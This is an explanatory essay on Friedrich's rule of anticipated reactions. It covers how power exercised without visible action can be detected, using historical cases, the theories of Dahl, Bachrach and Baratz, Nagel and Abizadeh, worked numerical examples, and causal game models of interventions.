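# The rule of anticipated reactions: detecting power that is exercised without visible action

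## What Friedrich's rule says, and why it makes power hard to see

The rule of anticipated reactions is the thesis in political science that people who expect a powerful party to object to something often drop it or change it beforehand, so the powerful party gets its way without ordering, vetoing or threatening anything. The German-born political scientist Carl Joachim Friedrich named the rule in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). This kind of influence is hard to study because historians and political scientists work mostly from events such as votes, orders, vetoes and dismissals. If Friedrich was right, a good deal of influence involves no such events, and there may be least evidence of it where the influence is greatest.

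Friedrich reached the rule near the end of a short chapter on what power is. He thought no adequate scientific answer to that question existed, so he listed some of power's properties instead of defining it. Power requires at least two people, lies in the relationship between them, and always mixes consent with constraint, by which he meant force. He wanted observers to judge the mixture by outward signs. Frequent killings and large confiscations would indicate a lot of constraint, while voluntary donations and enthusiastic parades would indicate a lot of consent.

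Influence does not fit this scheme well. Friedrich counted it as a form of power, and as probably the most important concept in political science after power itself, but he found it "very evasive". Most influence, he wrote, changes what people do "without any outward appearance of change". Even though the relationship may involve heavy constraint, an observer sees only people apparently doing as they please. He compared the influence of parliament or public opinion on a government to that of a courtesan on a king, which is just as hard to document. He thought influence was hard to see because the person under it anticipates how the other will react and acts accordingly.

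### The Foreign Office and the public

The main case came from British diplomacy. Someone once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a permanent official of the Foreign Office, how much public opinion influenced foreign affairs. Speaking privately, Crowe could recall only one instance, "the Venezuela imbroglio", in which the public had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy. His answer suggests that the public had very little influence.

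Friedrich drew the opposite conclusion. Crowe had forgotten, he wrote, that policy-making officials deliberated almost daily about how the public or Parliament would react to a particular step. They usually guessed right, so they seldom had to back down. On this reading, the small number of reversals reflected the officials' skill at forecasting and did not show how often a forecast had changed what they did.

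This evidence is weak because it consists of a private remark, retold without a date, and a general statement about what officials discussed. Considering a reaction is also different from yielding to it, since an official can think hard about how Parliament will react and still do what he had already planned.

The second case is better because it concerns a particular decision. Before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, hesitated to make clear whether Britain would fight beside France and Russia against Germany. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré and others later called that hesitation a major cause of the war. Grey feared the Liberal public, and believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight. We can therefore identify the act that Grey withheld and the reaction he expected, and we know that Crowe, who worked in the same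 office, bitterly opposed the policy. Friedrich thought Grey's forecast was correct. But nobody overruled Grey, so the episode would score zero by Crowe's way of counting. The claim that Grey would have spoken out if the public had been more warlike is still about something that never happened, and Friedrich asserts it more than he argues for it.

The one reversal that Crowe did remember was most likely the affair of 1902–03, when Britain joined Germany in enforcing the two countries' separate claims against Venezuela. The Spectator's *Governments and the Comprehension of Public Opinion* (1903), written while the quarrel was still going on, argued that ministers had no idea how unpopular the German alliance would be, either at home or in America. It said that any competent newspaper editor could have warned them, and that they would have refused Germany if they had foreseen the outcry.

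The magazine disliked the alliance and distrusted Germany, so its account of what ministers would have done is a critic's guess. If the guess is roughly right, though, the public's power became visible on this occasion because officials had, for once, forecast badly. An office that never made such a mistake might never supply a reversal for Crowe to remember. (It might still supply a few on purpose. The Spectator allowed that a ministry may see the storm coming and go ahead because it thinks the policy right.)

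What happened next fits the idea of anticipated reactions, because one visible reversal was followed by years of quiet adjustment. According to the historian Warren Kneer, the Foreign Office had pressed the claims of British creditors vigorously in 1901 and 1902, until the American and British reaction to the Venezuelan affair abruptly ended that policy. For the rest of Theodore Roosevelt's presidency, two successive Foreign Secretaries, Lord Lansdowne and then Grey, deferred to the United States. Even when British commercial and shipping interests pressed the government hard over American trade arrangements with Cuba, it did not respond strongly. But the officials were deferring to Washington in those years, whereas Crowe had credited British public opinion. An observer who attributes a visible reversal to the wrong party will also misattribute the quiet adjustments that follow.

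### From a reversal to pervasive influence

That matters because the rule requires tracing reversals. In his formal statement, Friedrich proposed that if an observer finds "one or more instances in which a previous decision or action is reversed", the whole political context "is likely to be permeated by the influence" of whichever person or group the observer can hold responsible for the reversal. This is narrower and odder than the slogan that subordinates comply in advance.

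Friedrich's rule infers from a few visible reversals that Parliament also influenced many decisions that nobody reversed. The inference depends on anticipation, since officials whom Parliament has overruled once know that it can happen again and plan around it. Friedrich presented the rule as a hypothesis, and only a wider search of decisions can settle whether a few reversals indicate much influence.

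Friedrich's wording also requires at least one reversal before anyone can infer hidden power, a condition that summaries of the rule tend to omit. Without this condition, a theorist could infer hidden power from the mere absence of conflict and attribute it to anyone, and no fact would count against the attribution. The condition also means the rule cannot detect the power of a party so feared that nobody has ever tested it.

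The rule also does not assume that influence runs downward from a superior. In the Foreign Office case, Parliament and the public had the influence, and senior state officials adjusted their conduct. Friedrich returned to the pattern later in the book when he discussed parliamentary committees. He thought that the existence of such a watchdog puts officials on their guard, and that they "will readily anticipate the reaction of a parliamentary committee". French ministers resigned in 1922 and 1925 after a hostile reception in committee, which they could read as a sign of how parliament as a whole would react.

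His contrasting example is Nazi Germany, where every newspaper writer had to belong to a government-controlled association, and a writer who lost membership lost the right to work. Only "martyr-saints", Friedrich wrote, would fail to anticipate the Propaganda Ministry's reactions, so a censor would have little left to cut.

Friedrich kept using the rule through the rest of his main theoretical work. His *Man and His Government* (1963) names the rule in the title of a chapter on influence, which is separate from the chapter on power and leadership.

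### Terms for the problem

Let A be the party whose power is in question, and B the party who may be complying. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave what became the standard definition of power over someone: A's power over B is measured by how far A can make B act in ways that B "would not otherwise" act. Applying this definition requires knowing what B would otherwise have done. That is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had some specified thing been different, and nobody can observe it directly. Dahl himself warned that any formal definition faithful to the ordinary meaning of power would be hard to apply in concrete research.

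Friedrich used the word "influence" for the form of power that mostly works without a visible command. An investigator has to rely on the decision record, which is the visible trace of proposals, votes, vetoes, orders and reversals. A reversal here means a visible act by which A undoes or blocks what B has chosen.

The word "policy" has a technical sense besides the everyday one. In the technical sense, a party's policy is a rule that fixes what the party would do in each situation, including situations that never arise. A president who would veto any tax on beer has that policy even if legislators never propose one, perhaps because they know the president would veto it. The decision record contains only what people did in the situations that came up, so it can leave out the part of A's policy that matters most to B.

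Advance compliance means doing what one expects another party to want before that party asks, threatens or acts. It is the most common response to an anticipated reaction, but not the only one. According to Friedrich, Grey's fear of Parliament also led him to conduct a more secret foreign policy than Britain had followed for a century. Grey tried to avoid the reaction he foresaw by withholding information from Parliament, which was not what Parliament wanted. Evidence that B thought about A's reaction is therefore not enough to show that A got its way.

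### An example with numbers

Suppose B must choose between two plans. Plan X is worth 10 to B and plan Y is worth 6. A wants Y, but A's only power is to strike down X. If A does so, Y takes effect instead, and B, having lost time and face, ends up with 2. B is unsure whether A would strike down X and puts the probability at p.

If B picks X, B gets 10 with probability 1 − p and 2 with probability p, for an average of 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p. Picking Y gives B 6 for certain. So B picks X only when 10 − 8p is greater than 6, which means p is below 0.5. Assume for now that B's estimate is accurate, so that A strikes down X with probability p whenever B picks it.

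| Probability of a strike (p) | Average worth of X to B | B picks | Cases in which A strikes | Cases that end in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | X | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | X | 30% | 30% |
| 0.49 | 6.08 | X | 49% | 49% |
| 0.51 | 5.92 | Y | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | Y | 0% | 100% |

An A who would strike three times in ten intervenes in 30% of cases and gets Y in 30% of cases, while an A who would strike nine times in ten never intervenes and always gets Y. Someone who ranked the two by counting strikes would therefore put the weaker one first. Fewer strikes don't reliably indicate more power either, because strikes become more frequent as A becomes readier to use them, up to just under half of all cases, and then stop at the threshold.

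The threshold depends on how much B loses when A strikes. If B lost nothing and still ended up with the 6 that Y would have brought from the start, X would be worth 10 − 4p, which never falls below 6. B could then try X every time at no risk, and A would have to act openly to stop it. The record stays empty because B loses 4 points by picking X and failing. For Grey, by his own estimate, the equivalent loss was the government.

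The same numbers can represent the Venezuelan affair if B's estimate is wrong. Suppose A would strike nine times in ten, but B believes the chance is one in ten. B values X at 9.2 and goes ahead, although X is really worth 2.8 on average, and A strikes in 90% of cases. The record now contains many visible uses of A's power because B underestimated it. Once B learns the true figure, the strikes stop. A is as powerful as before, but an investigator who looked only at the later years would find no evidence of that power.

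The opposite error leaves no trace. If B puts the chance of a strike at nine in ten but A would never strike, B picks Y every time, so A's behavior never corrects B's belief.

A record with no strikes is therefore compatible with very different relationships. A never strikes, whether p = 0 or p = 0.9. Only B's choice of plan differs, and that helps only an investigator who knows that B would have preferred X. If Y had been worth 11 to B from the start, B would have picked it every time without considering A, and the record of decisions would be identical to the one produced when B fears A.

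## Deciding what counts as power through anticipation

A record in which B always picks Y and A never acts against B fits Friedrich's rule, but it also fits at least five other explanations. An investigator should therefore decide which explanation is at issue before gathering more evidence. Five questions about B distinguish these explanations.

| Question | Verdict if the answer is no |
|---|---|
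| 1. Leaving A aside, would B choose X? | Agreement: B wanted Y anyway |
| 2. Did B have a belief about what A wants when choosing? | Coincidence: something unrelated to A ruled out X |
| 3. Does B expect A to react if B picks X? | Habit or devotion: B serves A's wishes without fearing any consequence |
| 4. Would B pick X if that expectation went away? | Acceptance of authority, or some other reason that was enough by itself |
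| 5. Is B right about what A wants and would do, and would B's belief change if A did? | Mistaken anticipation |

If Y is worth 11 to B and X only 10, both A and B prefer Y, and A's readiness to strike makes no difference. If B prefers X but drops it because the money ran out, without considering A, then A was just lucky. In Dahl's extreme example of coincidence, a man on a street corner says to himself that he commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but none of them has heard him and they would have done so anyway.

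In *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, the sociologists Samuel and Zelditch (1986) list four sources of B's beliefs about A: direct dealings, a third party's report, experience of similar people, and traditions that B has grown up with. Only direct dealings require any history between A and B, so an investigator who finds that A never threatened B should still look for warnings from colleagues, stories about predecessors, and the treatment of people in B's position elsewhere.

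### The sentry and the three men

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagined an armed sentry who tells an unarmed man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts. Suppose he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries. He knows what the sentry wants and may well expect to be shot if he walks on, but he would have stopped even if the sentry had no gun. Bachrach and Baratz concluded that the sentry had exerted no power over him, despite the threat. They called the relation authority, meaning that a person complies because the order is reasonable by their own values.

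Two more men come to the gate, and the sentry kills both for ignoring his order. The first is a saboteur. Bachrach and Baratz classed his killing as force rather than power, because the threat had failed to make him comply. The second man wants to die but cannot bring himself to commit suicide, so he ignores the order to get the sentry to kill him. They thought this man had power over the sentry, since he used the sentry's fear of dishonor and prison to get what he wanted. The two deaths would look identical in a decision record, so even a visible sanction doesn't show who exercised power.

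We can't observe what the soldier would have done if the sentry had been unarmed. Bachrach and Baratz expected the objection that their approach required mind-reading, and answered that courts routinely infer intent from conduct. They also admitted that B may not know his own motive. An ambitious young man who obeys his rich uncle's every wish may be unable to say honestly whether he does so because he admires wealthy men or because he wants the inheritance. A candid interview with B is therefore useful evidence, but it can't settle the fourth question by itself.

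People whom a record groups together may also comply for different reasons. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a Southern town whose white residents obey a federal court's desegregation order. Officials fear a contempt charge, and businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates think the ruling is right, while others reject it but accept the court's procedure. Some residents follow the people they most respect, and most conform with little awareness that they have changed their position. Only the officials and businessmen comply because they expect harm if they refuse. An investigator who treated the whole town as a single actor would overstate how much compliance came from fear.

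Bachrach and Baratz set four conditions for a threat to give A power over B. B must know what A expects, regard the sanction as a loss, care more about that loss than about what B would give up by complying, and believe that A would carry out the threat. They gave examples of each condition failing. A congressman may ignore a president's threat to campaign against him if he thinks the president's opposition would win him votes. Black protesters at Southern sit-ins knew they might be hurt, but cared more about the justice of their cause.

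The X/Y example shows that the conditions about the size of the loss and the credibility of the threat have to be applied together. With the original numbers, B gives way once the chance of a strike passes one half. If a strike would instead leave B with −30, X is worth 10 − 40p, and B gives way at any p above 0.1. Bachrach and Baratz required B to be convinced that A "would not hesitate" to impose the sanction, which is too strict because B will give way to a threat that is 85% likely to be a bluff if the possible loss is large enough.

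### Compliance that nobody asked for

Bachrach and Baratz's condition that B must know what A expects causes more trouble. They took it to require "clear communication" between A and B, so a sentry has no power over an intruder who is deaf or knows no English. Read literally, this requirement excludes most of the cases Friedrich had in mind, because in them B complies before A has said anything.

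Yet the same article ends with a case of silent compliance, taken from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there kept their grievances to themselves because they realized that the town's leaders could act against them and often did, even if "indirectly and unconsciously". The reference article *Nondecision Making* likewise counts anticipated reactions as a form of nondecision-making, the process that keeps grievances from becoming issues for decision. In that form, the weaker party decides not to make a demand.

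Bachrach and Baratz set the condition so that B would understand the alternatives, but B can understand them without a message from A, through any of the other sources that Samuel and Zelditch list. An investigator should therefore require only that B had a definite belief about what A wanted, not that A expressed it. However, when A says nothing, B's belief may be wrong and go uncorrected.

Bachrach and Baratz proposed a "rule of misanticipated reactions" in a footnote to cover errors. B grudgingly does what he thinks A wants, then finds out either that he misread A's wishes or that A never meant to punish him. Their wording covers only mistakes that B discovers, so it leaves out a B who wrongly fears a strike and never tries X.

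The two mistakes should be treated differently. If A wants Y but would never strike, B's compliance still follows A's wishes, because B would switch on hearing that A had come to want X. It is reasonable to call this power, though it would end the first time B tested it. If instead A wants X, or doesn't care, and B has misread A, then B gives up 4 points and A gains nothing. It would be odd to credit A with power for being misunderstood. The investigator should record B's loss as mistaken anticipation and leave it out of any estimate of A's power.

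B can also be right about what A wants by accident. An official who assumes that every minister wants spending cuts will be right about some ministers, but none of them controls what the official does. The fifth question therefore includes whether B's belief would change if A wanted something else.

### Which party is adapting?

All five questions depend on the investigator having put the labels A and B on the right parties. Bachrach and Baratz showed how this can go wrong with the example of a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority is likely to accept. Congress enacts them all. The president may be complying with Congress in advance, but anyone who counts legislative wins will conclude that the president dominates Congress.

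The numbers from the X/Y example apply here if the president takes B's place. He would like to send X, worth 10 to him, but Congress would reject it and leave him with 2, so he sends Y, worth 6. His success rate is 100%, the same as that of a president whom Congress always obeyed, who would get 10 each time. The two presidents differ only in how far what they sent was from what they wanted, so the investigator has to find out what the president would have sent to a Congress willing to pass anything. Bachrach and Baratz had already raised the same doubt in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) about a New Haven citizens' committee that never vetoed the mayor's proposals.

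Dahl offered a partial safeguard by requiring that A's attempt to exert power come before B's response. A researcher can then use a dated record of who took which position first to identify who is in charge. In Dahl's imaginary XYZ Corporation, the president announces policies and the top officials comply immediately, but every policy turns out to have come from the head of the sales department. The method works there because the head of sales voiced his positions. It fails for the U.S. president's bills because Congress need not say anything until a bill arrives, so the president's position always has the earlier date. His belief about how Congress would react came before the bill, and evidence of that belief would be in early drafts, estimates of likely votes and plans that the White House abandoned.

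Often both sides anticipate each other's reactions. Samuel and Zelditch point out that A also forms expectations about what B will do easily, what B will resist and how B might retaliate. In time, each side forms expectations about what the other expects. Samuel and Zelditch think open demands and threats become rarer as this happens, although they admit that others may not share this intuition.

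Suppose a president wants to spend 100 on a program and Congress wants to spend 40. The president sends a bill for 70 and Congress passes it unchanged. The investigator should go through the five questions twice, swapping the roles the second time. If the president would have asked a docile Congress for 100, Congress's expected reaction lowered his request by 30. If Congress would have voted for only 40 without the fear of a veto, the president's expected reaction raised its vote by 30. Both findings stand, so a figure halfway between the two positions is not evidence that neither side had power over the other.

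It is also possible that neither side had any power. If both wanted 100 but each wrongly believed that the other would insist on 70, they could settle on 70, which neither wanted.

### Must A do anything, or know anything?

Even if all five answers are yes, some writers would refuse to call the result A's power because A did nothing. Dahl thought that resources were inert until someone used them, and that there could be no "action at a distance". He measured power as the difference between the probability that B responds when A acts and the probability when A does not. Suppose A would strike X nine times in ten. B picks Y whether or not A issues a threat, so the difference is zero and, by this measure, A has no power. An A whom B does not yet fear could score much higher by making one believable threat. This ranking is backwards, and the political scientist Jack Nagel later revised Dahl's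 definition to deal with anticipation.

Dahl required action but not intent. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy reliably responds by going swimming, Dahl was willing to call this "negative power". Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, instead emphasized intent, accepting a community's inaction as a matter of power if an investigator could show that it was intentional.

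Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, criticize a subtler view held by the political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding. For Barry, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and power is the ability to overcome resistance, whether or not any occurs. Dowding adds that some groups, such as capitalists, are "systematically lucky" because the way society is structured gets them much of what they want without their having to act. He accepts that they may also be powerful, and tests for this by asking whether they can respond if someone challenges their interests.

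This gives a better answer than Dahl's measure does. If one A would strike three times in ten and another would strike nine times in ten, both are equally able to strike down X, so they have equal power. They differ in luck, because the second always gets Y without doing anything and the first never does. But luck is a strange name for the second A's advantage, since A's probable strike is the reason B picks Y.

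Lukes and Haglund similarly argue that luck can explain a lottery win but can't plausibly be the whole explanation when outcomes systematically match someone's interests. They also don't think power requires intent or a positive act. Investors exercise power when their decisions put unknown people out of work, and the United States showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change. For Lukes and Haglund, however, a failure to act counts as power only if A could have acted and others could hold A responsible for not doing so. They also require an investigator to show that power is present in every case, because benefiting from an outcome does not prove it.

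A may have power without being aware of it. *Two Faces of Power* criticized Dahl for looking for elite domination only in the form of a conscious cabal, when those who dominate may be "not conscious of it themselves" because nobody has ever seriously challenged their position. The X/Y example supports this, since B's calculation depends on what A would do and not on what A knows. A may never have thought about striking down X, because nobody has ever proposed X.

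This kind of power is hard to prove. If nobody has challenged A, there has been no reversal, so Friedrich's own condition for inferring hidden influence is not met. The claim that A would strike then rests on what similar parties have done or on A's evident interests. The idea that people can be dominant without knowing it is also hard to reconcile with the demand for clear communication that Bachrach and Baratz made a year later, because such people can hardly announce their terms. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), their reply to Debnam, locates power mainly in people who "direct their energy" to shaping norms and procedures, which sounds much more deliberate.

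In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh (2025) argues that power can be exercised without action. Abizadeh starts from the idea that power is the capacity to obtain what one might want. For A to exercise power on a particular occasion, A must favor the outcome, and outcomes in that kind of situation must vary with A's preferences, so that A would have got something else by favoring something else. Abizadeh calls the power "elicitory" when A gets the outcome without any intentional action.

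Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen work out what he wants and do it without being told. In one version they fear his revenge, which Abizadeh identifies as Friedrich's rule. In another the godfather is a figurehead who can't punish anyone, and the henchmen serve him because rival gangs would destroy them all if he fell. In the last he is old and bedridden, his rivals are gone, and his men can no longer imagine doing anything else. Abizadeh counts all three as power. The figurehead and the old man fail the third of the five questions, since nobody expects them to react. This is consistent with Abizadeh's view, because the questions test only whether A gets its way because B anticipates A's reaction, and A may have power over B in another way.

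In the X/Y example, this approach counts the feared A as powerful because B would pick X if A came to want X and B knew it. The A who would strike three times in ten has no elicitory power, because B picks X although A wants Y, and A has to act to get anything. If Y is worth 11 to B from the start, B picks it whatever A wants, and A merely benefits. Abizadeh compares this benefit to that of a reliable water system, which meets your desire for clean water every day but would not start supplying kombucha if your tastes changed.

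Abizadeh also narrows the disagreement between the two camps. If the godfather has already resolved to punish any failure, he is acting on a conditional plan, and Abizadeh accepts that his power works through intentional action. A godfather is strictly passive only if he would take revenge but has never considered the matter. Abizadeh argues that this godfather's power would be the same even if he were not disposed to take revenge, as long as his henchmen believed he was.

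Abizadeh's most extreme example is the owner of a small business who, for family reasons, will never move it. Hundreds of other small owners would leave if the government raised corporate taxes, so the government keeps taxes low. The immobile owner plays no part in causing this, but Abizadeh credits him with power because his preferences and those of the other owners change together. If they all came to want higher taxes to pay for a better-educated workforce, they would get them. For anyone applying Friedrich's rule, this stretches the idea of power too far. The government would probably ignore any single owner who changed his mind. It fears the mobile owners leaving together, and the immobile owner adds nothing to that threat. An investigator should credit the mobile owners with power as a group and count the immobile owner as a beneficiary.

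## Choosing the counterfactual to test

People who ask whether A has power over B usually also ask what would have happened without A. "Without A" could mean that A had lost the capacity to strike, wanted a different plan, or held back on just this occasion, and B might or might not have known. In the X/Y example these suppositions lead to opposite answers, so an investigator has to pick one before looking for evidence.

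### A causal model of the example

In the example, A's wishes and capacity to strike determine A's policy, which is to strike down X nine times in ten. B forms a belief about what A would do from whatever B has heard about A, and picks the plan that looks better given that belief. A then follows this policy in reacting to B's choice, and the choice and the reaction together determine the outcome.

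A's wishes can therefore affect the outcome either through A's reaction or through B's belief. When B puts the chance of a strike at 0.9, B picks Y, which leaves A nothing to strike. All of A's effect then comes through B's belief, so a change in A that B never hears about doesn't change the outcome.

The model also accounts for advance compliance without a later event causing an earlier one. B responds to evidence about A's policy, which A already had when B chose. The strike never happens, so it can't have caused B's choice.

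The table below shows seven changes to the example. The last column applies the same changes to a case where B agrees with A because Y is worth 11 to B instead of 6. If A came to want X, A would let either plan stand, since A's only power is to strike down X.

| What changes | B picks | Cases in which A strikes | Cases that end in Y | Cases that end in Y if B prefers Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Y | 0% | 100% | 100% |
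| Something would block A's strike this once; B doesn't know | Y | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A loses the capacity to strike; B doesn't know | Y | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A loses the capacity to strike; B knows | X | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A comes to want X; B doesn't know | Y | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A comes to want X; B knows | X | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B's estimate of a strike falls to 0.1; A stays the same | X | 90% | 90% | 100% |
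| Someone makes B pick X; A stays the same | X | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who tests only the counterfactual in which A's strike is blocked would conclude that A had no influence, because there was no veto here and blocking one changes nothing. This counterfactual is the obvious choice for anyone who studies vetoes or orders one at a time, since we find out what a veto did by imagining the same case without it.

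Lowering B's estimate to 0.1, as in the Venezuelan version of the example, changes B's choice a lot but the outcome only a little. Anticipation adds only 10 percentage points to A's success, because A could have got the rest by force. It would add 49 points if A struck 51% of the time. An investigator should look at B's choices to find out whether B is complying, and at outcomes to measure how much A gains from being feared.

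Making B pick X shows what A would do, but not why B had been picking Y. A would strike 90% of the time whether B had picked Y out of fear of A or had wanted Y all along. Similarly, if an experimenter proposed X on B's behalf and A vetoed it, the veto would show that A was ready to use its power, but not whether that readiness had ever influenced B.

### Dahl's measure and Nagel's objection

Dahl measured power as M, the difference that A's action makes to the probability of B's response. In his example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays if his professor leaves him alone, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him. M is therefore 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98.

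But Jones might already have heard that this professor fails students who skip his favorite books. The threat would then add nothing, so M would be zero, as it is for the feared A in the X/Y example. M is calculated as if the professor had no influence while silent, but Jones already knows that skipping the books would mean failing.

Estimating M from a decision record is harder still. If A never acts, the record has no cases from which to estimate the first probability, how likely B is to respond when A acts, so M is undefined. An investigator who reports M as zero is guessing that the two probabilities are equal.

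Dahl came closer to what anticipation requires when he adapted M to senators. He compared the chance that a bill passes when a senator works for it with the chance when the senator does nothing, then compared doing nothing with working against it, and added the two differences. The chance of passage when the senator does nothing cancels out, leaving the chance with the senator in favor minus the chance with the senator opposed. This difference shows how the chance of passage changes when A's position reverses. The measure still requires A to take a position, and it is only a correlation. As Dahl pointed out, a senator who guessed which way the majority would go and joined it would get a perfect score without influencing anybody.

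These are problems with M more than with Dahl's general idea. *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) defends him by arguing that he separated the abstract concept of power from the working measures that particular studies need, and that the abstract concept allows for power nobody can see. This defense seems right, though limited. "What B would not otherwise do" leaves open what "otherwise" means, and M is one way of defining it.

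However, Dahl also set conditions for calling something power. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected to two of them: that A must take some positive action, and that an investigator must be able to demonstrate a connection between A and B. Nagel argued that these conditions exclude influence through anticipated reactions and through the manipulation of information. In the X/Y example, an A who would really strike only three times in ten could get Y every time, instead of 30% of the time, by persuading B that A would strike nine times in ten.

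Nagel's remedy was to modify the economist John Harsanyi's extension of Dahl's concept. As Samuel and Zelditch explain, in Harsanyi's theory A promises a reward for complying or threatens a penalty for refusing, and B complies if the two together outweigh what B loses by complying. B loses 4 points by picking Y instead of X and would lose 8 in a strike, so B would give in to a threat. But the theory applies when B responds to an actual threat or promise, and A has made neither.

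Nagel's version multiplies each reward and penalty by the probability that B attaches to it. B then picks Y whenever 8p is greater than 4, so the threshold is still 0.5. A does not have to say anything, because p is B's own estimate.

The revision works only if researchers measure that estimate. Samuel and Zelditch complain that researchers typically assume people's estimates match the objective probabilities on average, and so lose sight of what was distinctive about the theory. The assumption is especially misleading here because B's choice depends on how often A would strike if B picked X, and the decision record shows only how often A strikes overall. A researcher who took the probability from the record would find no strikes, set p to zero and predict that B would pick X.

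### Changes that people know about

The results in the table depend on whether B knows about a change, a distinction that research on causal models of games has made general. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents a game as a diagram of who decides what, what each player can observe, and how choices and chance produce payoffs. It adds an upper layer for the players' policies and the game's probabilities and payoffs, with arrows showing which of these matter to each player's choice of policy. In the X/Y example, an arrow in the lower layer runs from B's choice to A's reaction. Friedrich's rule concerns the arrow in the upper layer, which runs from A's policy to B's policy.

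An intervention is a change to the game from outside. If the players learn of it before they settle on their policies, they can adapt, so the analyst changes the game first and then works out what policies they would choose. If they learn of it too late or not at all, the analyst works out what policies they would choose in the original game, then makes the change and keeps those policies fixed.

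Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker applying to a firm. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Its automated hiring system has data only on whether the applicant went to university.

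Suppose someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge. The firm's hiring policy stays the same, so the worker's average payoff is 3.5 if the firm hires graduates and −1.5 if it turns them away. Both hiring policies occur in equilibria of the game, which are combinations of policies in which neither side could gain by changing its own. A counterfactual about a game may therefore have a range of answers even when everyone is perfectly rational.

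Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows it. The firm can then no longer learn anything about an applicant from a degree. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring someone at random and loses 0.5 by turning them away, so it hires everyone. The worker averages 4.25.

We can isolate the effect of the firm's knowledge by running the same lottery without telling the firm. We start from an equilibrium in which every worker attends and the firm would reject anyone who didn't. Under a secret lottery, the half who attend still average 3.5 and the other half get nothing, so the overall average is 1.75. When the firm knows about the lottery, the average is 4.25. The lottery is the same in both cases, so the 2.5-point difference comes entirely from the firm's chance to revise its policy.

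B anticipates A when B's policy would be different if A's were. An intervention can therefore reveal anticipation only if it reaches B before B settles on a policy. A test that holds B's policy fixed rules out such a difference from the start.

The investigator needs to know when B learned of the change, because the date of the change itself does not reliably show which kind it is. Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction depends on what the players know when they decide, not on the order in which they move. If a court abolishes A's veto in January and B chooses a plan in March without having heard, B's policy stays the same, and the episode is no evidence of whether B had been complying.

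There is an exception when B checks before every decision whether A's veto is still in force, and has a standing rule to pick X if it isn't. B's policy already covers that case, so abolishing the veto will change B's choice without any revision to the policy, as long as B learns of the change before choosing.

A test can also fail because the change is too small. Hammond and colleagues count A's policy as relevant to B's if at least one change in A's policy, with everything else held constant, would alter which policies are rational for B, even if other changes would not. If A's readiness to strike fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and everybody knew, B would still pick Y. If it fell to 0.4, B would switch to X, and A would strike in 40% of cases. A reform that weakened A without bringing the risk below B's threshold would therefore make it look as if B had never taken A's readiness to strike into account.

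### When only one side knows

In Hammond's framework, either every player learns of an intervention or none does. The framework also assumes that the players know the true probabilities and payoffs of the game, so it cannot represent a B who is wrong about A. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) relaxes the first restriction by letting each player know about a different set of changes. It applies the changes in stages, and after each stage it fixes the policies of the players who will learn nothing more before making the next change.

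In one of their examples, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, must each decide whether to cooperate with the other or defect. They serve two years each if both defect and one year each if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free. Each is therefore better off defecting, whatever the other does. Someone then falsely tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. If Alice expects Bob to cooperate, she no longer has a reason to prefer defecting, so she may do either. Bob still defects. If Alice picks at random, the two serve an average of 4.5 years in total instead of 4.

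Mishra and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The new rule can be real but hidden from Bob, or someone can announce it to Alice and cancel it before Bob decides. Both give the same result because Alice acts on what she believes.

Lowering B's estimate to 0.1 works like the second method. It reveals A's hidden power but leaves B worse off, since B's average falls from 6 to 2.8.

A better test would be a case in which A loses the capacity to strike, and B finds out but A does not. B switches to X, which shows that fear of A had been holding B back. Nine times in ten, A then tries to strike and fails, which shows that the fear was justified. The one change provides evidence about both parties, nobody has told B anything false, and B ends up with 10. Such cases must be rare, since A will usually be among the first to know that it has lost a power, but a court ruling that takes effect before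 A's staff have absorbed it might come close.

The same reasoning applies when A becomes more willing to strike. If A secretly raises its chance of striking from 30% to 51%, B keeps picking X and A gets Y 51% of the time. If A announces the change and B believes it, A gets Y every time without striking. Mishra and colleagues treat such a public commitment as an intervention on A's policy. In one of their games, a player raises its payoff from 2 to 3 by committing to a move that would otherwise be a mistake, because the other player sees and responds to the commitment.

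### The preference-flip effect

The preference-flip effect is how much B's choice or the outcome changes when A's wishes are reversed and B learns of the reversal. It quantifies Abizadeh's requirement that outcomes vary with A's preferences. The effect on the outcome is the probability of Y when A wants Y minus the probability of Y when A wants X and B knows it. The effect on B's choice is the same difference in the probability that B picks Y.

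If A would strike nine times in ten, the effects on the outcome and on B's choice are both 100 percentage points. If A would strike three times in ten, the effect on the outcome is 30 points and the effect on B's choice is zero, because B picks X either way and A gets its 30% by striking. The measure therefore ranks the two correctly, whereas a count of strikes puts the weaker A first. In this example, subtracting the strike rate from the effect on the outcome also shows how much of A's power is hidden, which is 100 points for the feared A (100 − 0) and zero for the other (30 − 30).

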